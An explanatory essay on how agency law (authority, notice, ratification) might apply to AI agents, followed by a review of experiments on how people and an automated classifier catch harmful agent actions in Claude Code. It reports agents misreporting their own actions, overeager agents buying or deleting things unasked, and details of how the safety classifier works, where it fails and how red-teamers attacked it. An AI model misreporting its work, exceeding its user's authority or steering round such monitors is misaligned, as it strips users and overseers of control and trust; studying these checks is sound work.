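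Software can keep accounts easily, but it is worse at telling a principal what she needs to know. Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) list several reasons in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Models often express too much confidence in wrong answers, and the reasoning they write out does not faithfully record how they reached a decision. They can also be wrong about what they have done. In one case, an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted names from its memory, but it had only removed them from a stored file, and they were still in the text of the current session. Agents are also bad at forecasting their own costs. The same model can use up to thirty times as many tokens (the small units of text for which users pay) on one attempt as on another at the same coding task.

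An agent's knowledge can count against his principal even if he never shares it. Under § 5.03, courts treat the principal as having notice of any fact that her agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to his duties. The American Law Institute highlights a 2018 case in which a federal appeals court applied this rule to homeowners whose roofers had opened packages of Tamko shingles. Tamko had printed its terms on the wrapping, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners, although they had not opened the packages themselves.

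The detergent offer works in the same way. If the shop's page states the twelve-month term and the assistant reads it, the householder cannot tell the shop that she did not know. (Ratification has a stricter rule about what the principal herself must know.)

The law also restricts when an agent may pass the work to someone else. Under § 3.15, he may appoint a *subagent* only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so, and he remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt explains that this authority normally requires some sign of the principal's consent, except in an emergency when the agent cannot reach her. Software agents can create or call on other agents without any such sign. Kolt asks whether those agents should report only to the agent that appointed them or also to the user, who may know much less about them. Software cannot be answerable to the principal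 as a human agent is under § 3.15, so a user who wants assurance that someone is answerable has to find out which company is responsible for each agent.

### Whether software can be an agent at all

Strictly, none of these rules applies to software, because it is not a legal person. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary.

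Kolt applies agency law to AI agents by analogy. Judges have long dealt with vague instructions and hidden information, and he thinks their solutions can guide the design and regulation of AI agents, though he doubts that the law's remedies transfer easily. An agent designed this way would interpret an instruction as a sensible assistant would and ask when in doubt. A court could take the analogy further and use the tests of actual and apparent authority to decide which of the agent's acts bind the user.

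Cheong and colleagues object that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the companies that train the model, host it and build the application all shape what an AI agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of their paper, shows how the roles change from case to case. A traveller who books through an airline's AI agent is the third party, because the software acts for the airline. When a literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's book, the author's agent is the agency, not the software.

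The draft concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service. That would help the householder a good deal, because a company can owe her duties to inform and account, and can pay damages. But the draft notes that contracts can modify these duties, and that providers often use their terms of service to limit customers' remedies.

### Software as a tool

The more established view is that software is a tool and its acts are the user's own. On this view, when the agent clicks "subscribe", the law treats the householder as having clicked it herself, so no one needs to ask whether she authorised the click.

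Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which defines an *electronic agent* as a program that someone uses to act without a person reviewing each step. Under § 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. Ordinary law determines the content of the contract, but the act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might act autonomously and left courts free to adapt the definition.

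UETA lets an individual escape the effect of her own error when she is dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to correct it. This rule would not help the householder, because it does not cover errors by the program she sent to do her shopping.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, is more explicit about whose act it is. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This exception might cover an order for 5,000 bottles of detergent to a private address, but it would not cover the subscription, because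 the shop had no reason to think it was unexpected. The model law has no force until a legislature enacts it.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, shows how far the tool view can go. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange off from outside prices. The exchange's software began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying about 309 ether for them from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm. When market data ran out, B2C2's program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

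B2C2 won on the contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. A program can't know anything, and these programs did only what their programmers had told them to do, so the majority held that what mattered was what the man who wrote B2C2's program knew up to the time of the trades. He had not known that anyone would trade at the fallback price by mistake. The one dissenting judge would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Nobody had seen the trades before they happened, and the outcome did not depend on whether anyone had authorised them.

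This reasoning is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. Nobody programmed the householder's agent to take the subscription. The developer trained it and she gave it an instruction, but neither had this offer in mind. The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, so the decision does not settle whose knowledge would count here.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. That was not the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused to pay. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, and a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's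 website, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than a purchase.

In both cases a business had to accept the consequences of what software did, although in *Quoine* the business that lost had not set the disputed price. A householder who shops through an AI agent supplied by another company has much less control over it than Air Canada had over its chatbot. A court might therefore be more sympathetic to her, but the view that the agent is a tool does not in itself justify that sympathy.

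### Where the results differ

Often the two approaches lead to the same result. The differences appear when the householder tries to get out of a purchase.

| Situation | Agency law by analogy | Software as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a limit that the shop could not know of | Binds her if her conduct gave the shop reason to believe in the agent's authority | Binds her |
| The agent buys from a shop she has never dealt with | May not bind her, because the shop may have only the agent's word | Binds her |
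| The order is obviously absurd | Does not bind her, because the shop could not reasonably believe in it | Binds her unless the law of mistake, or a rule like UNCITRAL's, lets her out |
| She let similar purchases pass before | May bind her by widening the agent's authority | Binds her regardless |
| She wants compensation for the error | A human agent might owe it, but software cannot pay | Any claim is against the companies that made or supplied the software |

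The purchase from an unfamiliar shop shows the difference most clearly. If the agent is treated like a human agent, the householder could argue that she had never dealt with the shop and had done nothing to suggest that the agent could commit her for a year. The shop might reply that she gave the agent her card details. If the agent is only a tool, her instructions do not matter unless the shop knew about them, so an accurate log of what she permitted in January is no defence. She would have to rely on the law of mistake, on consumer rights or on disputing the card payment. The tool view therefore gives her more reason to prevent a bad purchase, through an approval step or an enforced limit, than to collect evidence about it afterwards.

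### Doing the law's work in software

Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents are tools, but they use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They think software design can solve several of these problems better than legal duties do. An agent usually acts on other systems through *application programming interfaces* (APIs), which are fixed formats for requests between programs. The other system can require credentials, enforce a limit or reject the request.

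In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a historian asks an agent to acquire works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy of one rare book costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been raising their prices in response to each other. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment. More cautious users can ask their bank for an alert about any purchase over, say, $250. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain how they have understood a task before they do anything irreversible, so that the user can correct them.

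They concede that such controls do not make an agent loyal. The agent might pay $350 for a record player that another shop sells for $300, because its developer earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The purchase would not trigger an alert, because the user had set a limit of $450. They propose that developers train agents to avoid conflicts of interest, as the law requires of human agents.

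Card checks would normally stop the $24 million book purchase, because hardly anyone has that much credit, but a card with a $5,000 limit would have paid for a $4,000 book. The checks also miss unwanted purchases of an ordinary size, like the detergent subscription. Desai and Riedl cite a real case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking. The reporter found out from a credit card notification.

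Desai and Riedl also maintain that software, unlike a human agent, can be made to inform its principal "with little room to disobey". This claim is hard to reconcile with the misreporting that Cheong and colleagues describe, at least when the information comes from the agent itself. The claim is much more convincing for the bank's alert, which the agent does not write.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone had validly granted it. When the agent took the detergent subscription, the payment provider could confirm that the card was good and the amount was under the limit, but not that the householder had agreed to a year of deliveries. The paper proposes registering every agent to a legal person and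 attaching the agent's legal limits in a form that software can check before each act. If the shop's system had read "no commitments beyond the current month" and sold the subscription anyway, the shop could no longer claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

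## Legal doctrine: what a principal must know to approve an act afterwards

A shop that cannot rely on the agent's authority could still argue that the householder accepted the subscription afterwards. By May she has received and paid for three deliveries of detergent and used it to wash her clothes. Whether this amounts to ratification depends mostly on what she knew while she was using it.

No court appears to have decided whether the user of an AI agent ratified something the agent did, so these rules apply to software only by analogy. If a court treated the agent as her tool, the purchase would have been hers from the start, and she would have nothing to ratify. For now, the example goes back to assuming that her agent is a human assistant.

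### How ratification works

DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the householder can ratify without the shop's agreement. DeMott was the Reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in charge of drafting it. Its §§ 4.01 and 4.03 allow ratification only if the assistant acted on the householder's behalf or claimed to. If a neighbour signs up for a year of cheap detergent for himself, she cannot take over his contract by saying she approves.

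She can accept in words, for example by telling the shop that the subscription is fine. She can also accept through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that she consents, such as keeping the goods. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation that someone else took on for her if she knows of it and accepts its benefit.

Binding a principal who stayed silent is harder to justify, because contract law normally requires a person's own assent. Harris (2024), in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, looked for a justification in fifteen Supreme Court cases. He concludes that the courts were deciding whether to treat the agent's assent as the principal's, rather than whether she had assented herself. They could treat it as hers if she knew the material facts and then approved, tried to profit from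 the deal or waited too long to object.

Under § 4.06, a ratification does not bind the householder if she was unaware of material facts when she made it, unless she knew that she lacked them and chose to go ahead anyway. The assistant's own knowledge cannot count as hers here. If it did, the requirement would protect nobody, because he always knows what he did. In California, Section 2314 of the Civil Code lets a principal rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

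She must also act in time. Under § 4.05, a ratification has no effect if it comes after events that would make it unfair to the third party. If the shop withdraws from the deal in April, she cannot ratify it in May.

She also has to accept the whole deal. She cannot keep the discount and refuse the twelve-month term, because the shop never agreed to the discount without the term. According to DeMott, most legal systems reject partial ratification for this reason, at least where it would affect the third party. Approving the deal also makes the householder responsible for how the assistant got it. If he told the shop that she was a student, she takes on the legal consequences of that lie.

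A principal who ratifies an agent's unauthorized act normally gives up her claims against the agent, but not if she ratified only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's illustration, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can ratify the loan to claim what is left in the bankruptcy and still sue the agent. A user who keeps a bad purchase because returning it would cost even more might make the same argument against the company that supplied her AI agent.

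### How specific consent has to be

How much detail consent requires depends on what the principal is consenting to. DeMott places ratification among the kinds of consent that require more detail.

| What the householder consents to | What her consent must cover | Words that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Future acts within a general task | The task | "Restock the household goods every month" |
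| A conflict of interest | A specific transaction or a type of transaction | "You may use shops that pay you a 2 per cent commission" |
| An unauthorised act that has already happened | That act and its material facts | "I accept the detergent subscription, $8 a month for twelve months" |

Under § 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, which covers conflicts of interest, an assistant who takes commissions from shops breaches his duty of loyalty unless the householder agrees. He must act in good faith when seeking her agreement, and he must disclose whatever he knows, or should know, would affect her judgment, unless she tells him she would rather not hear it. She can agree to a type of transaction in advance only if she could reasonably expect it in the ordinary course of his work. Telling him to "do whatever you think best" would not cover commissions, and by analogy, a vague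 line about "partner relationships" in an AI company's terms of service would not cover them either.

The householder could give the assistant very wide authority by saying "whatever you buy is fine" before he buys anything. If she says it afterwards about what he has already bought, she probably ratifies nothing. DeMott treats open-ended acceptance of past acts as ineffective because it does not specify which conduct the principal is accepting. A button that approved everything an AI agent did last month would have the same defect.

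DeMott's example is *George J. Siener v. Joyce Zeff*, a 2008 decision of the Colorado Court of Appeals. George Siener hired an attorney to sue over a car accident. Without asking him, the attorney settled the case for $25,000, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. Siener, who by then had no lawyer, heard about the settlement from The Hartford, the other driver's insurer. He applied to a state fund that compensates victims of dishonest attorneys, received $25,000 and kept it. About a year later a new attorney revived the lawsuit, and the defendants argued that Siener had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money. The trial court agreed and dismissed his case.

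The appeals court reversed the dismissal because the evidence conflicted on whether Siener had ratified the settlement. He had written to the fund that he never agreed to the amount, but in an affidavit he filed later, he called the stolen money his portion of the settlement. The fund's paperwork did not say that accepting its cheque might mean accepting the settlement. The record also did not show that he knew he could repudiate the settlement, which the defendants had the burden of proving. The court sent the question back to the trial judge. If Siener had not ratified the settlement, he could continue the lawsuit only if he put the $25,000 in escrow, so that he could not keep the settlement money while suing.

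On this view, a principal must know both the terms of the deal and that she can refuse it. A log of the price, the seller and the twelve-month term would not be enough if the householder assumed that she could no longer refuse once the agent had clicked.

### A free option

DeMott also looks at ratification from the third party's side. The right to ratify works like a financial option, which lets its holder see how prices move before deciding whether to buy, except that the principal doesn't pay for it.

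Suppose the shop has no claim based on apparent authority, so the householder is free to choose. A year of detergent costs $96. If the price elsewhere rises to $130 a year while she is thinking about it, she can ratify and save $34. If it falls to $70, she can refuse and save $26. The shop, believing it has a customer, may meanwhile have turned others away. (With detergent this hardly matters, but with a shipload of copper it would.)

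In the United States, she can ratify without telling the shop. The shop might then have to prove her decision from her own records, and a time-stamped log would make that easier.

Countries limit the principal's option to ratify in different ways. American law lets the third party withdraw before the principal ratifies. Under English law, a later ratification overrides the withdrawal because it takes effect from the date of the original deal. In Germany, the third party can demand an answer from the principal, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. Dutch law also allows such a demand, but the third party may not be able to withdraw just to get a better deal elsewhere.

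The option is probably less important in American practice than in theory. DeMott notes that in American cases third parties, not principals, nearly always raise ratification, usually to make a company pay for something its agent did wrong. The knowledge requirement then protects the principal, and the parties dispute how much the principal knew.

### Two firms and what they knew

That was the dispute in two cases about unlawful phone calls and texts, both heard by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts automated calls and texts to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. Courts use the Restatement to decide when a company is liable for a contractor's violations. The Restatement's rules on ratification cover these wrongs as well as purchases.

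In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), Flemming Kristensen received a text offering him up to $5,000. Three payday lenders had hired LeadPile to find customers, LeadPile had hired Click Media, and Click Media used thousands of small "publishers", including AC Referral, which sent the text. The lenders and LeadPile could not ratify what AC Referral did because it had never heard of them and had not claimed to act for them.

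Click Media was AC Referral's principal, so the result depended on what Click Media knew. Their contract allowed AC Referral to advertise by text and required it to obey the TCPA. Kristensen argued that these terms gave Click Media a duty to check. The court disagreed, because advertising by text was an ordinary form of marketing and not a "red flag" that would lead a reasonable person to investigate. Click Media contacted AC Referral about allegedly unlawful texts in April 2012 and March 2013, but the lawsuit covered only texts sent before mid-January 2012.

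The court used an illustration from the Restatement to show when a principal is bound by her approval despite not knowing all the facts. A principal knows that the chandelier her agent bought came out of an old building, and she accepts the purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, she has to pay for it even though she did not know about the wiring, because she knew enough to check.

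Fourteen months later, a different panel of Ninth Circuit judges decided *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019). Shyriaa Henderson had stopped repaying her student loans, which United Student Aid Funds (USA Funds) owned. USA Funds hired Navient to manage the loans, and Navient hired debt collectors. Henderson said the collectors called her every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had not given in connection with the loans.

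USA Funds had no contract with the collectors, but it could see Navient's daily, weekly and monthly reports on them, and it audited them every year. The majority read the audit findings from 2000, 2009 and 2010 as showing calls to numbers that the borrowers had not agreed to. USA Funds noted "improper collection practices" and recommended "corrective action". Navient kept using the collectors, and USA Funds still accepted the money they collected.

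Two of the three judges thought a jury could find ratification on either of two grounds. The first was that USA Funds knew what the collectors were doing and accepted the benefits. The second was that it knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but it did not, which the majority called "willful ignorance". The majority suspected that USA Funds had set up the arrangement to avoid liability. USA Funds had set no standards for the collectors' work, had not monitored how they traced borrowers' phone numbers, and had forwarded complaints to Navient.

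Judge Bybee dissented. Federal rules required lenders to trace missing borrowers, and automated dialling was legal in itself. Only combining the two broke the law, and he saw almost no evidence that USA Funds knew this was happening. The audits checked samples of at least 150 accounts, and the improper calls they found could have been wrong numbers. USA Funds had also reported problems to Navient, which sometimes withheld payment from collectors or suspended them. Bybee thought the audits showed disapproval, and that treating them as proof of consent came close to strict liability, under which a company is liable regardless of fault.

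Bybee read the audits more carefully than the majority did. But at that stage the judges had to view the evidence in Henderson's favour, and the majority decided only that a jury should hear it, not that USA Funds was liable.

The decision still appears to stand. In May 2019 the Ninth Circuit denied a rehearing in *Henderson*, and none of its active judges asked for a vote on whether a larger panel should hear the case. The panel amended one paragraph to explain that an earlier decision against ratification by a stranger to the agency relationship had applied California law. Lawyers for companies criticized the ruling. The law firm Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification* (2019) warned of wide effects on agency law, and TCPAWorld's *Federal Common Law and the TCPA* (2019) called the evidence weak and expressed hope that later decisions would limit the ruling.

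### Records as evidence against their owner

Click Media won its case without having investigated, whereas USA Funds' own audits became the main evidence against it. A lawyer who read only these two cases might therefore advise a client to keep fewer records.

That would be poor advice for most principals, who need records to object to a bad deal in time. Ignorance also stops protecting a company once something looks wrong. After USA Funds had seen warning signs, its failure to monitor became another argument against it.

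Other cases suggest that a principal's response to a problem matters more than whether she found it. The majority in *Henderson* contrasted USA Funds with the home security manufacturers in *Hodgin v. UTC* (2018), which had investigated complaints about their retailers' calls and ended their agreements with the offenders. In *Hossfeld v. Allstate*, decided in June 2026 by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, a subcontractor that Allstate had never heard of called a man on Allstate's do-not-call list twelve times. TCPAWorld's *ARE YOU IN GOOD HANDS?* (2026) reports that the court required proof that Allstate knew the material facts before its inaction could count as ratification. The court also noted that Allstate had promptly traced the calls and later barred its agents from using the companies involved. It refused to reconsider in July, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit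 Stands By Ruling That Insurer Is Not Liable* (2026).

*Hossfeld* is also stricter than *Henderson* about benefits. The *Henderson* majority had pointed to loan payments in general. In *Hossfeld*, the calling campaign had produced hundreds of insurance policies, but the man who sued had bought nothing. *Unanimous Seventh Circuit Panel Limits TCPA Liability For Downstream Telemarketers* (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026) explains that Allstate had therefore kept no benefit from the calls to him.

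A principal can also avoid ratifying an act by giving the benefit back. TCPAWorld's *REFUNDED AND DISMISSED* (2026) describes a Texas case in which a man bought life insurance to prove that an insurer was behind 163 unwanted calls. After he cancelled, the insurer sent him a cheque for $90.36. He never cashed it, but the judge still held that the insurer had kept nothing and so had not ratified the calls.

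These cases oblige a firm with many AI agents to follow up on problems an audit finds. The firm whose auditor found three wrong purchases among 500 now has reason to think there are more among the other 9,500. The audit is evidence of care if the firm fixes the cause and returns what it can. But if it just files the report and keeps the goods, a supplier could argue that it chose not to know about the rest. Forkast reports a warning that ratification could bind companies to contracts their AI agents made outside the intended limits, and that one flaw could repeat across millions of transactions.

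The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification* (2025), would make such an argument much harder. It requires the principal to have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act, with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". A jury that followed those words literally could never find ratification through wilful ignorance, and probably not through silence either. The court revised the instruction in 2025, but the comment beneath it cites decisions from 1963 and 1974, not *Kristensen* or *Henderson*. Model instructions do not override a court's decisions, so a judge in a case like *Henderson* would presumably have to add to the wording. State courts can be less demanding. CACI, California's model civil jury instructions, quotes a decision that found no error in an instruction that did not tell jurors the employer must actually know of the misconduct.

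The strict wording and the Restatement's exception can be reconciled. A principal normally needs full knowledge, but the exception covers one who realises that she lacks it and accepts the act anyway. She still has to know which act she is accepting, as the buyer of the chandelier did.

### The unread log

In the next example, the agent is software again. The householder has told it to buy one bottle of unscented detergent for about $11. It orders a case of six lavender-scented bottles for $54 from a shop she has never used. The activity log lists the product, price, seller and right to return the case within 30 days. She doesn't read the log, puts the case in a cupboard and opens a bottle two weeks later. In the seventh week, she notices the charge and disputes it. For this example, the assumption is that a court applies agency law by analogy and finds that the agent had neither actual nor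 apparent authority.

The shop would argue that she kept the goods and used them. She could see that the six bottles were lavender, so she knew both the number and the scent, and knew this was not what she had asked for. That gave her a reason to check the log, where she would have found everything else. Like the chandelier buyer, she went ahead without looking. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) makes a related argument about screens that let customers review a transaction before it is final: a customer who could have corrected an error and chose not to has arguably adopted the result.

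She would answer that ratification is a choice and she never made one. A person can have access to a log without knowing what is in it, and if she assumes that her agent got the order right, she does not realise that she is missing anything. A parcel on the doorstep is as ordinary as Click Media's text messages. Nobody told her she could refuse the order, a point that mattered in *Siener*, and the shop has the burden of proof.

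She could cite *Martin v. Hickman*, an 1897 Arkansas Supreme Court case, for the bottle she has already used. Martin sent an agent to buy Hickman's interest in a house for $75 and a release from a debt. According to Hickman, the agent also promised that Martin would pay a $147 note. Martin sold the house and didn't hear about the promise until about eighteen months later. The court held that keeping the benefit was not ratification, because Martin could no longer give the house back when he learned the facts.

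The shop probably has the better case. The label showed the mistake, the householder had weeks to react, and she still has five bottles she could have returned. If the agent had bought the right detergent but with a hidden twelve-month term, she would have the better case, since one correct bottle in a box would give her no reason to open the log.

So the result depends more on whether something gave her a reason to read the log than on the unread log itself. An alert reading "your agent changed an item, tap for details" would be such a reason, even if she swiped it away. Although these alerts help users who respond to them, a user who ignores one is in a weaker legal position than if she had never received it.

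A useful summary would need to give her the facts that ratification requires. Mondaq's *Contracting by agent* lists choices that an agent's permission might not cover: the merchant, item, price, substitute, bundle and timing. The cases add some less obvious items. She needs to know about any continuing commitment, and about anything the agent told the shop to get the deal, since she will have to answer for it. After *Siener*, she should also know that the order went beyond her instructions, that she can refuse it, and by when. All of this would fit on a phone:

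"Your agent ordered six bottles of lavender detergent for $54 from a shop you have not used before. You had asked for one unscented bottle, about $11. There is no subscription. The agent gave the shop only your name, address and card. You can refuse this order and return it free until 14 April."

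## Controlled experiments: how well people and software catch harmful actions

The summary on the householder's phone protects her only if she reads it and notices what is wrong. The 60 per cent catch rate in the earlier examples was an illustration, but researchers can measure real rates by planting mistakes in an agent's work. The largest experiment in this section is about programming, where one careless approval can delete a company's data.

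### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people's answers to these prompts with the output of a *classifier*, a program that sorts proposed actions into those to allow and those to block.

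Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

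The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

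With catch rates this low, approval steps are worth their cost only when mistakes are expensive. In the earlier example of 50-cent reviews, a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of mistakes is worth paying only if a mistake costs more than about $370. If the reviewer catches 5 per cent, a mistake must cost more than $1,000.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests why catching harmful actions is so hard. Someone who approves each step has to judge it as an expert would, foresee its side effects, follow the agent's plan and remember what the agent has already done, while pursuing their own goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that concluded from fifty quick approvals that its user likes such commands could therefore be badly wrong.

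### What the testers had to lose

The testers had no money or data of their own at risk. A programmer whose own database is about to be deleted might read the prompt more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than people are in everyday work. The experiment can't show which effect is larger. Still, real stakes would have to raise the human catch rate more than sixfold to match the classifier's.

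The drop over a session is less certain than the overall result. Testers who click through prompts quickly see more of them, so those who got past 50 may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random. It also has a commercial reason to favor fewer prompts, because it sells the agent and users are more likely to buy one that interrupts them less.

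The figures don't apply directly to shopping either. Recognising a dangerous command takes technical knowledge, whereas the householder knows which detergent she uses. But a twelve-month term in small print is less obvious than the testers' commands, which were clearly dangerous.

Catch rates also say nothing about false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands and been useless.

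### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports the false alarms and explains how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Most actions never reached the classifier, because the agent could read and search files without a check, and could also edit files inside the project, where the user can review and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions went to the classifier, which is itself a language model.

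The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own comments because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved. Anthropic also withholds the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, because attackers can hide instructions there. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. A shopping classifier of the same design would receive the agent's click on "subscribe" but not the page that stated the twelve-month term.

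The first pass over each action gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about the same material more carefully. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

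| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through, which is a reasonable trade-off when harmless actions greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The 17 per cent figure is rough because it represents about nine actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

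The classifier also has to determine what the user authorised, much as a court does when it applies the test of actual authority, but its rule is stricter than the law's. It treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not permit the agent to delete a batch of branches.

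Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from this part of the decision. The classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, but did not mention overwriting the project's history. The classifier could also wrongly treat an earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

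When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it must turn to the user. People then review only a few cases that already look suspicious, which uses their attention much better than reviewing everything.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a safety testing company, attack the classifier with artificial examples. After changes, the classifier missed 7 per cent of them, down from 12 per cent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it had conceded that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

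### Approving a plan or approving each step

A plan gives a reviewer more context than a prompt about a single command, because it shows the whole task. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of single commands. But they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes when they review plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of approval with 248 people from an online recruitment site. An agent using GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, wrote a plan for each of six simulated tasks and then carried it out. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. One group could only watch, a second could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each step,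 and a fourth could do both.

The participants were poor judges of plans. Three of the six plans had flaws, and at most 27 per cent of people in any group judged any one of these correctly. Editing helped with the currency plan, in which the agent had combined two transactions into one step, but only about one in eight people who edited it got the right result. Editing also made the three good plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

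Approving each step significantly improved results on one task, the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The share of participants who got a correct trip rose from 6 per cent without any involvement to 23 per cent with step approval, so more than three-quarters of those who could correct the agent still got the wrong trip. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and approve got 56 per cent right and reported a heavier mental load than those who only watched, who got 54 per cent right.

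Today's agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did. This probably makes the damage to good plans more relevant, because a user who edits a good plan can improve it only slightly but can make it much worse.

Plans still help users tell an agent what they want. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. In doubtful cases, a language model determines whether an action needs approval. In a study with twelve users, most edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences. Several wanted the option to suggest an alternative instead of only approving or rejecting an action.

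The same paper measures the value of advice by replacing the user with another language model. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3 per cent of 162 research and reasoning questions. When it could consult a simulated user who had a human-written plan for the solution, it completed 51.9 per cent, and it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. This is encouraging for agents that ask good questions, but the simulated user never got tired and supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of tasks. The result shows the value of a well-informed adviser, and an ordinary user approving a purchase may not be one.

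### How often to stop

Users can approve an agent's work at selected points, rather than at every step or only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that chooses those points. For each possible point, it adds the time the user needs to confirm the work so far to the expected time for finding a mistake, correcting it and redoing the later steps. It then picks the set of points with the lowest total. Mistakes accumulate quickly, so an agent with an 87.5 per cent chance of getting each of eight shopping steps right gets all eight right only 34 per cent of the time.

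In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the stopping points the model chose cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. They saved 29 per cent of the time when the agent made its mistake early, but added 4.5 per cent when it made the mistake late. For the householder, this suggests a check soon after the agent interprets her request, before it fills a basket with the wrong things.

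However, the agent made a mistake in six of each participant's seven trials, so people had good reason to look for one. By contrast, Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command in a session. Also, in the model, any user who stops to check finds the mistake. The study is good evidence about the consequences of checking too late, but it doesn't show that people catch rare mistakes.

### Wrong results that look right

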